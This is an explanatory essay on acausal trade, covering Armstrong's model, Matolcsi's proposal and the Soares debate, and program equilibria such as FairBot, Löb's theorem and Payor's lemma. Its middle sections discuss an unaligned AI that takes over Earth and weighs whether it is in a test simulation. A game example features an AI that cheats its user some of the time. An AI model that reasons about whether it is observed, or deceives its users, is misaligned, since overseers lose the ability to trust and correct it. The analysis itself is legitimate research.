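Armstrong (2017), in the series *Acausal trade*, models the problem as agents in separate rooms. An agent exists in room i with probability pᵢ and wants to maximize a utility function uᵢ. Agents can act only in their own rooms. They never meet, may not know how many rooms there are, and can only guess what the others want. Each can give up some of its own utility to raise another's.

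Doubt about whether a partner exists reduces the expected return just as doubt about values does, and the two probabilities multiply. If giving up 1 unit provides 100 for the other agent, and that agent has a 20% chance of working out what we want, helping is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 5% likely to exist.

In Armstrong's own example, help gets more expensive as an agent gives more. Once it has raised its partner's utility by x, the next bit of help costs it x per unit, so a gift of x costs x²/2 in total. If two such agents certainly exist, each should give 1 unit. This costs each of them 1/2 and brings in 1, for a gain of 1/2. If each thinks the other exists with probability q, a shared policy of giving x is worth

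qx − x²/2

The expected gain is highest when x = q, so each gives q units and expects to gain q²/2. That is 0.5 when both are certain the other exists, 0.125 at even odds, and 0.005 at 10%, a hundredth of the original. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease" because a partner that may not exist is less likely to send anything, and if it does exist, it sends less because it has the same doubts about us.

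In this example some trade is always worthwhile, however unlikely the partner, because the first bit of help takes almost nothing from the giver. If each unit of help took an extra 0.1 from the giver, the best gift would be q − 0.1, and trade would stop once q fell to 10%.

Having many possible partners can make up for each one's low probability of existing. An agent with 100 possible partners, each 10% likely to exist and each needing separate help, expects to gain 0.005 from each, or 0.5 in total. That is as much as it would gain from one partner that certainly exists.

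But each side must consider the other likely enough to exist. We know that we exist, but we have no way to tell anyone beyond the horizon. If a distant civilization thinks that anything like us is unlikely to exist, it will refuse to trade, however sure we are that it exists. Very unusual civilizations therefore have little to gain from acausal trade.

### Insurance against never being born

Armstrong also considers partners that certainly don't exist. One might think all possible agents should keep the bargain they would have made before knowing which of them would exist. In his example, a being tells you that someone with very different and, to you, stupid values had an even chance of being born in your place. Should you now spend some of your resources on those values, as the two of you might have agreed beforehand?

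Armstrong argues that one cannot trade with a civilization that may not exist. An agent that expects to face problems like the coin toss with the $10,000 prize can profit by becoming, in advance, the kind of agent that pays. But nobody can adopt a policy before existing, and an agent that already exists only loses money by this bargain. He compares it to insurance against not existing, which always comes too late. He makes an exception for an agent that might itself be a simulation, run before the real agents exist so that they can negotiate. And if the worlds where the other person was born are real, and you care about what happens there, he regards the deal as ordinary acausal trade.

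### Weighing infinitely many partners

If every possible history happens somewhere, every possible civilization exists, and q is 1 for all of them. We then need to know how large a share of the world each kind makes up, and we can't find that by counting. Suppose there are infinitely many art lovers and infinitely many suffering reducers. If we list them alternately, half are art lovers. If we list two art lovers for every suffering reducer, two-thirds are, even though both lists contain the same civilizations.

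A measure solves this problem by giving each kind a weight. In infinite space, we could use the frequency of each kind within larger and larger spheres around some point. In the many-worlds interpretation, quantum mechanics provides the weights. If a particle has a 90% chance of going left, the two branches weigh 0.9 and 0.1, even though there is one of each. In Tegmark's multiverse of mathematical structures, we could halve a universe's weight for every extra bit needed to write down its laws. A universe whose laws took 10 more bits than another's would count 1/1,024 as much.

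Two civilizations can agree on all the facts and still use different measures. Suppose each can again turn 1 unit of its own into 100 for the other. Civilization A thinks its own universe weighs 1,000 times as much as B's, while B thinks the two weigh the same. To A, the 100 units that B provides are worth only 0.1, less than the 1 unit A gives up, so A refuses an exchange that B would gladly accept. Both could still gain if B gave up 20 units for every 1 that A gave up. A would then receive 20 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 2 units by its own measure for the 1 it gave up, and B would get 100 for 20. But they can't negotiate, so B would have to work out A's measure as well as A's values.

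Different measures can also produce trades that shouldn't happen. Suppose each side thinks the other's universe weighs 10 times as much as its own, and each unit one side gives up provides only 0.2 units for the other. Each side weights the 0.2 units it receives by 10 and counts them as 2, so both agree to the trade. On any single measure, though, A gains only if B's universe weighs more than five times as much as A's, and B gains only if the reverse is true, so at least one of them must lose. The trade resembles a bet between two people who are each sure a different horse will win, except that no race will ever show who was right. If a measure only expresses how much someone cares about different worlds, perhaps neither has made a mistake.

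### Paying an AI to spare its makers

Matolcsi (2024) proposes a trade of this kind in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose humanity builds an unaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, and it takes over. A similar civilization elsewhere may have built an AI that shares its goals, and then spread across much of its universe. Matolcsi wants that civilization to simulate many societies on the verge of creating AI, so convincingly that a newly powerful AI can't tell whether its world is one of the simulations.

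The simulators watch what each AI does after taking over. It passes the test if it leaves the people alive and free on their planet and rewrites itself so that it will never harm them. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then give it 10 real planets. If it fails, the best it can expect is a computer to run on. An AI that has taken over the real Earth faces the same choice, without knowing that its Earth is real.

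Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if its world is a simulation. It should spare humanity if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Despite his title, Matolcsi says there is no trick, because the luckier civilization really does give up planets. It gives up more planets than it saves, so someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy lives would consider this a bad deal. Matolcsi would accept it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

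The AI may have to give up more than one planet, since protecting Earth might slow its expansion into space. Using Ord's estimates and a guess about how close other expanding civilizations are, Matolcsi calculates that a year's delay would reduce the resources the AI could reach by at most a hundred-millionth.

The survivors must also want to keep their side of the trade once they are safe. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, doubts that promises people make now could bind the survivors. If only one history is real, they would be giving something up to rescue a world that never existed, much like Armstrong's late insurance. Anthony DiGiovanni, also commenting there, says he intrinsically cares only about the real world. If both histories are real, as the many-worlds interpretation implies, the survivors would be saving actual people.

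### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, replied to Matolcsi that the survivors wouldn't know which AI to compensate. If the survivors think 2ᴺ different AIs are equally likely to have taken over elsewhere, their uncertainty, measured as entropy, is N bits.

Suppose an AI controls one real world, and one surviving civilization simulates one of the 2ᴺ candidates, chosen at random. The chance that it chooses this AI is 2⁻ᴺ. The AI's probability of being in the simulation therefore halves with every extra bit.

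With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 candidates, so the probability is about one in a million. A reward of 10 planets is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a planet to the AI, and the survivors would have to offer more than a million planets to change its mind. With 30 bits the probability is about one in a billion, and they would have to offer more than a billion planets. They could simulate all the candidates instead, but then they would have to reward all of them.

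The share of resources the survivors can give any one civilization shrinks in the same way. If they divide everything they own equally among the candidates, each gets about a millionth with 20 bits and a billionth with 30. Either way, they could give each candidate a planet, since a large galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars. But if they must compensate each AI for a year's delay, at a hundred-millionth of a universe each, they would need about 1% of their resources with 20 bits and about 11 times everything they own with 30.

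Soares feared that the true number was much higher. By his estimate, at 75 bits the survivors couldn't buy even one star for each candidate. He imagined that only one in a billion branches of humanity survives, which already accounts for 30 bits. Each survivor could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion failures and spend a millionth of its resources on it. On average, each failure would get 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe, which by his figures is still tens of millions of stars.

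However, the survivors would have to choose among civilizations that really failed, not among all those that plausibly might have. Soares compared this to a gas that started out squeezed into one corner of a box. A plausible arrangement of the gas today is easy to describe, but if we ran time backward, almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner. He guessed that the survivors would still have at least 50 bits of uncertainty after enormous effort, making 80 in all, and thought they could easily have 1,000.

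### Why the bits can cancel

Matolcsi replied that the AI doesn't know what is real any better than the survivors do. If half of all civilizations fail, and each one that succeeds runs two simulations of failure, then an AI that has just taken over should think, before considering any details, that there is a two-thirds chance it is in a simulation. It then learns details such as how strong gravity is and how many eyes its makers have.

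If there are 1,048,576 equally likely sets of such details (20 bits), a real AI and a simulated AI each have a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of seeing these particular ones. The two factors cancel, so the AI should still think it is two-thirds likely to be in a simulation. The same would be true with 30 or 1,000 bits.

The trade also balances. Suppose there are 1,048,576 worlds ruled by AIs, each with a different goal, and equally many surviving civilizations. Each survivor simulates an AI with a randomly chosen goal and gives it 10 planets. Any one survivor will almost certainly not pick the paperclip maximizer, but on average each AI gets 10 planets devoted to its goal in return for the one it gave up. Matolcsi concludes that the variety of the AIs' goals doesn't matter, provided the survivors can sample them fairly accurately.

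They might get some of this information with little effort. *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, points out that even a simulation made for entertainment would show who held power after advanced AI arrived, what they valued and whether they wanted to trade. The simulation's owners could sell that information.

If the samples are inaccurate, some of Soares's penalty returns. Suppose only one in 1,024 simulated AIs is of a kind that ever really arises, and an AI of that kind knows this. The odds that it is in a simulation fall from 2:1 to 2:1,024, or about 0.2%, and 10 planets are no longer enough. The penalty arises because the survivors' guesses are 10 bits more spread out than reality. But Matolcsi saw no reason to think that a young AI would know the real distribution better than a civilization with the resources of many galaxies.

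After discussing a possible bet with Matolcsi, Soares called part of his own argument "straightforwardly incorrect". He agreed that AIs should accept such offers even when the entropy is high, as long as they can't predict any difference between the values of real and simulated AIs. By accepting, the AIs as a group would control more resources. He also accepted that the survivors could avoid guessing by waiting for real aliens in their own region to build an unaligned AI, and then testing that AI.

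Soares still thinks the elaborate scheme amounts to "sale to local aliens". Survivors who meet an AI could buy its makers from it in an ordinary trade, and an AI that expected such buyers would save copies to sell. He expects the results to be strange more often than pleasant, because some buyers would have purposes of their own.

The commenter dxu thinks Soares conceded too much. dxu argues that simulators could run only a tiny fraction of the histories they consider possible, so an ideal reasoner in an ordinary-looking history should conclude that it is probably real. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool, but thought this mattered little if the survivors could use local aliens. Matolcsi's plan depends less on fooling a superintelligence, because it calls for the AI to commit itself while it is still young.

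### Whom would the survivors save?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the rescuers don't have to be human, because more competent aliens could save less competent ones, as in an insurance pool. He guessed that evolved species control half of all resources, and that a hundred-millionth of expected resources would be enough to keep humanity alive. Even if evolved species controlled only a thousandth of all resources, they would need to use only about a hundred-thousandth of what they had. He added that they would have to use more resources to save civilizations in places with greater measure, and that they might disagree about the measure.

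Soares expected this insurance to take a lot of resources. If building a safe AI is too hard for us, it may also be too hard for most of the other members. Other bidders might also offer the AI more to do something else with the planet.

He also described a tradeoff in who would help us. People in histories that split from ours recently would care most about us, but if we fail, nearly all of them probably fail too. Histories that split off long ago contain more survivors, but those survivors have many more failed civilizations to save.

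Greenblatt thought Soares underestimated how many close relatives of our civilization would survive. A single quantum event a few decades ago could have decided whether someone like Soares was born. If such a person reduces the risk by even one in 10 billion, the surviving share must be far greater than one in 2⁷⁵. Greenblatt admitted that a surviving share of one in 10 billion would still make trade difficult. The survivors would have enough resources to provide planets for everyone, but compensating every AI for a year's delay would take about 100 times what they had.

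These problems are less serious for people who don't mind which civilizations they save. Survivors who want to rescue a particular civilization must distinguish it from all the alternatives, and each extra bit of uncertainty halves the resources they can devote to it. If they want to help a whole class, they only need to know roughly how common its different members are. A commenter on Matolcsi's post compares this to resurrecting people by generating random data. Each attempt almost certainly produces the wrong person, but if enough people try, everyone gets resurrected somewhere.

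Trade between classes has a weakness, because a member that knows it is unusual can take advantage of the others. Armstrong imagines that one person among a huge number of humans has a decision process unconnected to everyone else's and happens to gain control of humanity. Distant civilizations can't know this, so they will treat humanity almost exactly the same whatever this person does. That person can therefore accept their help and give nothing in return. If every agent were unusual enough in its own way, there might be no acausal trade at all.

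## What happens when each side simulates the other?

A civilization could protect itself from cheats by simulating each partner first, then cooperating if the simulated partner cooperates and defecting otherwise. A partner that knew this would have a good reason to cooperate, but it might want the same protection.

Suppose civilizations A and B both adopt this plan. To find out what B will do, A simulates B. The simulated B needs to know what A will do, so it simulates A, and that simulated A begins to simulate B. Each simulation needs the result of the one inside it, so none ever finishes, even on a faster computer.

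The problem disappears if B decides without simulating anyone. A then needs only one simulation, and B has a reason to cooperate if it expects A to run one. But A and B can't discuss which of them should simulate the other.

### Programs that can read each other

Game theorists study this problem with program games. Each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf. Each program receives the other's source code and chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though others had described such games since the 1980s.

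Suppose the programs play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| A player's own action | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If the players choose actions directly, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. In the program game, both can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then get 3, and a player who submitted a different program would get at most 1.

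These programs only compare texts, so they never get stuck in a loop, but they defect at the slightest difference. In episode *49* (2026) of Daniel Filan's podcast, Oesterheld points out that cooperation would break down if one player left an extra space or wrote the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Players could avoid this by agreeing on an exact text beforehand, but distant civilizations can't talk to each other.

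### FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that responds to what the other program does rather than how it is written. The program, called ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against FairBot and copies the move that program makes.

When two FairBots meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. But each run has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating its opponent, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the one it simulated, so the real program cooperates too.

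A chain contains 1/ε runs on average. If ε is 0.1, that makes ten runs, nine of them simulated. The other player's real program starts its own chain, so the whole game takes 20 runs on average. Only about one chain in 200 has more than 50 runs.

Oesterheld compares FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. FairBot does much the same in a game played only once, with simulations in place of the earlier rounds.

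The two players don't need to choose the same ε. One can set it to zero and always simulate, since the other's random stops are enough to end the chain.

### How large can ε be?

A larger ε saves computing but makes FairBot easier to exploit. A program that always defects gets 5 when FairBot cooperates blindly and 1 when FairBot simulates it first. On average it gets

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

When ε is 0.1, a program that always defects gets an expected payoff of 1.4, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. Always defecting does better than cooperating only if ε is more than 1/2.

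Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose a program cooperates with probability p. FairBot then cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the other program's average payoff is

3pc + 5(1 − p)c + (1 − p)(1 − c) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

When p is 1, the payoff is 3 and its slope is 1 − 3ε. If ε is greater than 1/3, the slope is negative, so a program can gain by defecting with a small probability. If ε is 1/3 or less, the payoff rises up to p = 1, so full cooperation gives the highest payoff.

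For example, with ε at 0.4, a program that always defects gets 2.6, but one that cooperates 90% of the time gets 3.014. The calculation covers every program the other player could submit, because FairBot gives the simulated program the same input as the real one. This means no one can write a program that cooperates only when FairBot is simulating it.

The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) uses a game where defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, and where ε can be as high as 2/3. The paper shows that FairBot also cooperates with certain programs that search for proofs about each other instead of running simulations.

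Filan suggests that FairBots with a very small ε waste a lot of computing, since they simulate each other for a long time without learning anything. Oesterheld agrees, but says that a program could analyze the code first and predict this. It could then pick the length of the chain of simulations at random instead of running them. That would require understanding the other program, not just running it.

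FairBot also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway, even though it could safely defect against them. Filan finds this sad. Oesterheld replies that a seemingly unconditional cooperator may be part of a more complicated strategy. A player might randomly submit either an unconditional cooperator or a program that first checks how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. An opponent that exploited the first program would lose the cooperation of the second. Tit for tat has the same weakness, and many people still consider it a reasonable strategy.

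### Three players are much harder than two

Now suppose there are n players, and each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates all the others. Each run starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) new simulations on average. With two players this number is below 1, so the process dies out. With three players and ε at 0.1 it is 1.8, so the average number of simulations is 1.8 at the first level, 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth.

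The expected total number of runs is finite only if each run starts fewer than one new run on average. For three players, this means ε must exceed 1/2. If ε is 0.6, each run starts an average of 0.8 new runs, so the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. Ten players would need an ε above 8/9, so each program would simulate the others less than one-ninth of the time.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that lowering ε can prevent a program from ever finishing, as well as slow it down. With three players and ε below 1/2, a program finishes with probability at most ε ÷ (1 − ε). If ε is 0.1, this is 1/9, so the program runs forever at least 8/9 of the time.

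Each program could instead simulate one other player at random, which brings the average back to 1/ε runs. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1 unit and each defector keeps 2. If one player defects, the others can defect too without knowing who defected first.

Simulating only one other player fails when a player needs to know whom to punish. In one game, players 2 and 3 can each give everybody 3 units or keep 8. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 units from that player and giving them to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, player 3 may have been punishing player 2 for defecting first. In that case, punishing player 3 would reward player 2.

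A civilization could avoid some of these difficulties by treating each partner separately. If what it did for each partner depended only on that partner, and every other civilization did the same, it could run one FairBot chain per partner. A thousand partners would then take a thousand times as much computing as one. This doesn't work when a single action benefits many civilizations at once, as upholding a shared norm would.

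### Making all the simulations stop together

Cooper and colleagues solve the halting problem by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. A program starts with an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. If that is the first number on the list, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the players, including itself, and gives them the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front.

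Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.07. The real program must pass two numbers before it reaches one below 0.1, so it runs some simulations that start at 0.35 and others that start at 0.07. Those that start at 0.07 act immediately. Those that start at 0.35 first simulate everyone starting at 0.07. Every branch therefore ends at 0.07, however many players there are.

The program can treat the results as the history of a repeated game. The simulations that start at 0.07 are the first round, those that start at 0.35 are the second, and its own decision is the third. Unlike FairBot, it can use several rounds of history to determine which side defected first.

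The process now always ends, but it can still take an enormous amount of computing because it repeats the same simulations. With three players and nine numbers to get through, a program would start 4⁹ − 1 = 262,143 simulations, directly or indirectly, of which only 27 would be different. If ε is below 1/2, the average running time is still infinite unless the program stores and reuses each result. The number of minds the nested simulations might contain therefore depends partly on whether the program saves its results.

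### Do the players need the same random numbers?

The results are best when all the real programs receive the same list of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that the players can then sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. But everyone must use the numbers in the same way and treat a player's use of private random numbers as suspicious. Filan points out that even Earth has many public sources of randomness, and it isn't obvious which one everybody would choose.

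Distant civilizations can't watch the same coin toss. They could all calculate the digits of π, but these wouldn't be an adequate substitute. Simulations receive the list with the first numbers missing, so a program that recognized the beginning of π would know it wasn't being simulated. It could then defect without any simulation having shown that it would.

Each program can instead use a private list and give it to all the simulations it runs. The simulations still stop together, but different players may now see different things. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. If one runs off with the gold, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can prevent this by both hiring a lawyer, but then everyone gets 9.

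Suppose one pirate defects three-quarters of the time, at random. Each of the other two simulates this pirate with different random numbers and sees a defection three-quarters of the time, regardless of whether the pirate will actually defect. If they respond by hiring a lawyer, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the defector averages 10.75 gold pieces, which is more than cooperating would earn. If they respond by stealing, the defector still averages about 10.66. Under a mild condition about halting, no programs that rely only on simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating without shared random numbers.

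Distant civilizations may be in a simpler situation than the pirates. In Treutlein's model, a civilization's payoff can be the sum of what each region provides, so the effect of one region's help doesn't depend on what the others do. Cooper and colleagues prove that private lists are enough for games of this kind. In one such game, player 1 moves units between players 2 and 3, and full cooperation is stable if ε is below 1/6. The math maximizers would be harder to accommodate because they gain nothing from a second proof.

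### When only one side simulates, and has to pay

One-sided simulation avoids the regress, but it doesn't always produce full cooperation. In one example, Ann receives $3, which she can keep or send to Ben. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Ben can either keep it all or return $4 and keep $2. Ann simulates Ben's program, which may choose at random, and sends the money only if the simulated Ben returns $4.

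If Ann runs the program once, Ben does best by being fair three-quarters of the time. He then receives the money three-quarters of the time and keeps an average of $3 of it, so he averages $2.25 overall, compared with $2 if he were always fair. But if Ann runs the program twice with different random numbers and requires both results to be fair, Ben does best by always being fair. This example, from Cooper and colleagues, needs no random stops because Ben never simulates Ann.

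In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a case where the simulator has to pay. Alice has $100,000 in savings and can let a company's AI invest it. If the AI is honest, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it is dishonest, the company takes her savings and the profits, $150,000 in all. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI before she decides, and the AI can't tell whether she has done so.

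Alice would prefer to save the $7,000 cost of the simulation and trust the company, but if she always did that, the company would cheat her. In the cooperative equilibrium, the company makes its AI dishonest 7% of the time. Alice runs the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. There is also an equilibrium in which the company usually cheats, so Alice walks away without running a simulation.

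If the simulation became cheaper, Alice would still use it five times out of six. That frequency makes honesty and cheating equally profitable for the company, whose profits don't depend on the price of a simulation. Instead, the company would cheat less often. If a simulation cost $1,000, the AI would be dishonest only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

In a game where one player can gain only what the other loses, simulation benefits only the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which simulation harms both sides, because cooperation requires the simulated player to have some privacy.

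### Watching a simulation together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine two AI agents that watch the same simulation of their interaction, rather than simulating each other separately. One simulation isn't enough to make them cooperate. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, any agent that sees one must be real. The real agents know that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect.

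The remedy is to let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. To prevent an endless chain, the device has some probability, say 1%, of not running each new simulation. An agent that has watched a series of nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or in a simulation that other agents are watching.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that mutual simulation makes a single game equivalent to a repeated one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real interaction to the last. Only the last round determines the payoffs, but the agents never know which round is last.

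Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in one of the simulations. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that considers defecting has a 1% chance of being in the real round, where it would get 5 instead of 3. There is a 99% chance that others are watching, in which case they would defect too and the real agents would get 1 each instead of 3. By defecting, the agent therefore expects to gain 0.02 and lose 1.98. Cooperation is stable as long as the chance of refusal is no more than 1/2.

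This argument requires simulated agents to care about what happens in the real world. Kovarik and colleagues assume that they do, and that they care about their simulated world only for its effect on the real one. A simulated agent that wanted the best for its own world might defect even if this harmed the real agents.

Joint simulation also allows unfair outcomes, just as repeated games do. One agent could insist on defecting whenever the number of nested simulations was divisible by ten, while the other still had to cooperate. The victim would get about 2.7 on average, which is less than the 3 it would get from a fair deal but more than the 1 it would get if it refused and both defected.

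### A distant civilization's program is a guess

All these results assume that players can read each other's source code, run each other's programs or watch a joint simulation. Distant civilizations can do none of these things, because nobody can send them the code or build a device that connects them. Each would have to guess the other's program.

Oesterheld says that even two humans can't play this way, because neither has source code that the other could run. At best, each has a vague model of how the other thinks. Institutions are somewhat more transparent. For example, the German government can read American laws and learn about the people who work for the American government. Nobody can get this kind of information about a civilization beyond the horizon.

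Guessing is especially risky in a long chain of simulations, because every level depends on another guess. Suppose two civilizations use FairBots, and each real or simulated FairBot guesses the other's program correctly with probability g. Suppose also that a program based on a wrong guess always defects. If C is the probability that a FairBot cooperates, then

C = ε + (1 − ε)gC, so C = ε ÷ (1 − (1 − ε)g)

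This gives the following chances of cooperation:

| ε | 99% of guesses right | 95% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 1/3 | 98% | 91% | 83% |

When two FairBots could read each other's code, ε made no difference to whether they cooperated. Here a small ε makes the chain longer, which gives the civilizations more chances to guess wrong. The table is pessimistic in assuming that every wrong guess produces a defector, since some would not.

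Even a low chance of cooperation could be worthwhile if help were worth 100 times what the giver gave up. But each side's guess about the other must depend on what the other is really like. If A can only simulate a typical civilization of B's kind, B can take A's help and give nothing back, like the unusual human in Armstrong's example.

B then has a reason to cooperate only if its choice is evidence about what others of its kind do. ECL relies on the same correlation between choices, which A's simulations can't create.

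## Can they reason about each other without simulating?

When two civilizations simulate each other, something has to keep the simulations from going on forever, as the random stops in ε-grounded FairBot do. A proof can avoid this problem because it can establish what a program will do without running it. For example, if a program starts at 0 and adds 2 a trillion trillion times, we can know without running it that the result will be even, because adding 2 to an even number always gives another even number.

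It is less obvious that this works when each program's behavior depends on what it can prove about the other.

### Two programs that look for proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code and then look for proofs. Its FairBot, which predates Oesterheld's, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

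When two of these FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation would fit this rule, but mutual defection seems to fit it just as well.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they cooperate. Let ⊢ x mean that a formal system proves x, and let □x be the statement, within the system, that a proof of x exists. Löb's theorem is then:

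If ⊢ □x → x, then ⊢ x.

If a system can prove the statement "if x is provable, then x is true", then it can prove x. This holds for any system that includes Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

Löb's theorem implies that a reliable system can prove □x → x only when it can already prove x. For example, a consistent system can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This is surprising because whatever a reliable system proves is true, so one might expect it to prove □x → x for every x, including false ones.

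Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so

□A → B and □B → A

A proof that both cooperate would also give a proof about each of them, so both would then cooperate:

□(A and B) → (A and B)

The system can prove this line from the programs' source code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B". Both programs find the proof they need and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show this.

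The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms, provided they share enough logic to carry out the argument. This helps civilizations that can't agree on identical code beforehand.

Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate, since cooperating with them would gain it nothing.

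Some people may find this unfair to unconditional cooperators. The paper's counterexample is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put this person in the hospital, with a small chance of an outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. In terms of payoffs, the virus is cooperating, yet nobody thinks the person should repay it by infecting friends.

### Payor's lemma

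James Payor found a related result with a simpler proof:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the lemma by letting x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". The group counts as trustworthy if □x → x is true, meaning that everyone cooperates if there is a proof that everyone will. By the lemma, if a proof of the group's trustworthiness is enough to make everyone cooperate, everyone will cooperate.

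The proof uses two rules. If the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. And if it proves that a implies b, it also proves that □a implies □b.

| Line | Statement | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If x is true, anything implies it | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1 and the two rules | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy |
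| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4 and the first rule | The group is provably trustworthy |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

To apply this to two programs, let x mean that both cooperate. Each program looks for a proof of □x → x and cooperates if it finds one. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate, which is the assumption in line 3. Line 5 shows that the proof exists, so both programs can find it.

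Neither program can exploit the other. If one of them finds a proof of □x → x, then by Löb's theorem the system also proves x. Provided the system proves only true statements, the other program must cooperate too.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* extends the method to groups whose members use different proof systems. The argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that proves Löb's theorem first. In the comments, Payor describes the idea behind the lemma. If Alice notices that Bob's decision depends on what he thinks she will do, she should realize that her own choice determines what he will find when he thinks about her, rather than go on to consider what he thinks she thinks.

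### Proofs of limited length

The FairBot in these arguments can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real reasoner can do. Critch (2016; published in a logic journal in 2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. It implies that two FairBots that consider only proofs of at most k symbols will still each find a proof that the other will cooperate, if k is large enough.

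The search is finite, but checking every possible text is still infeasible. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols. Barasz and colleagues accept that even the finite versions of their programs might require impossibly long computations.

Such programs can also behave in unexpected ways. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out how a range of them would play against one another and verifies the results in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. AI agents wrote most of the Lean code.

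One of the programs, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. Another, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates by default, because the argument showing that two DupocBots cooperate also works with cooperation and defection swapped.

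When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The outcome was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues found a short solution. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof about their game into an equally long proof about the mirror-image game, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

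They also corrected a mistake in a 2022 paper by Critch and two colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". The earlier paper said that this program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but with a large enough k it defects against everyone. If the program finds the proof, it defects, which makes the statement true because an if-statement is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, whatever the other program does.

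A limit on proof length can also prevent cooperation with a program that would cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. It will cooperate with DupocBot, because no such proof exists. But to prove this, DupocBot must show that the other program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether that proof would fit within DupocBot's limit. If it doesn't, DupocBot will defect against a program that cooperates with it.

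### Are arguments cheaper than simulations?

Critch argues that civilizations wouldn't use nested simulations to reach an agreement, because writing arguments or proofs about each other would take much less computation. With three players, the nested simulations described earlier could require 262,143 runs. Payor's argument takes six lines for any number of players, even though it is about agents that reason about each other. Someone still has to check that each player follows the required rule.

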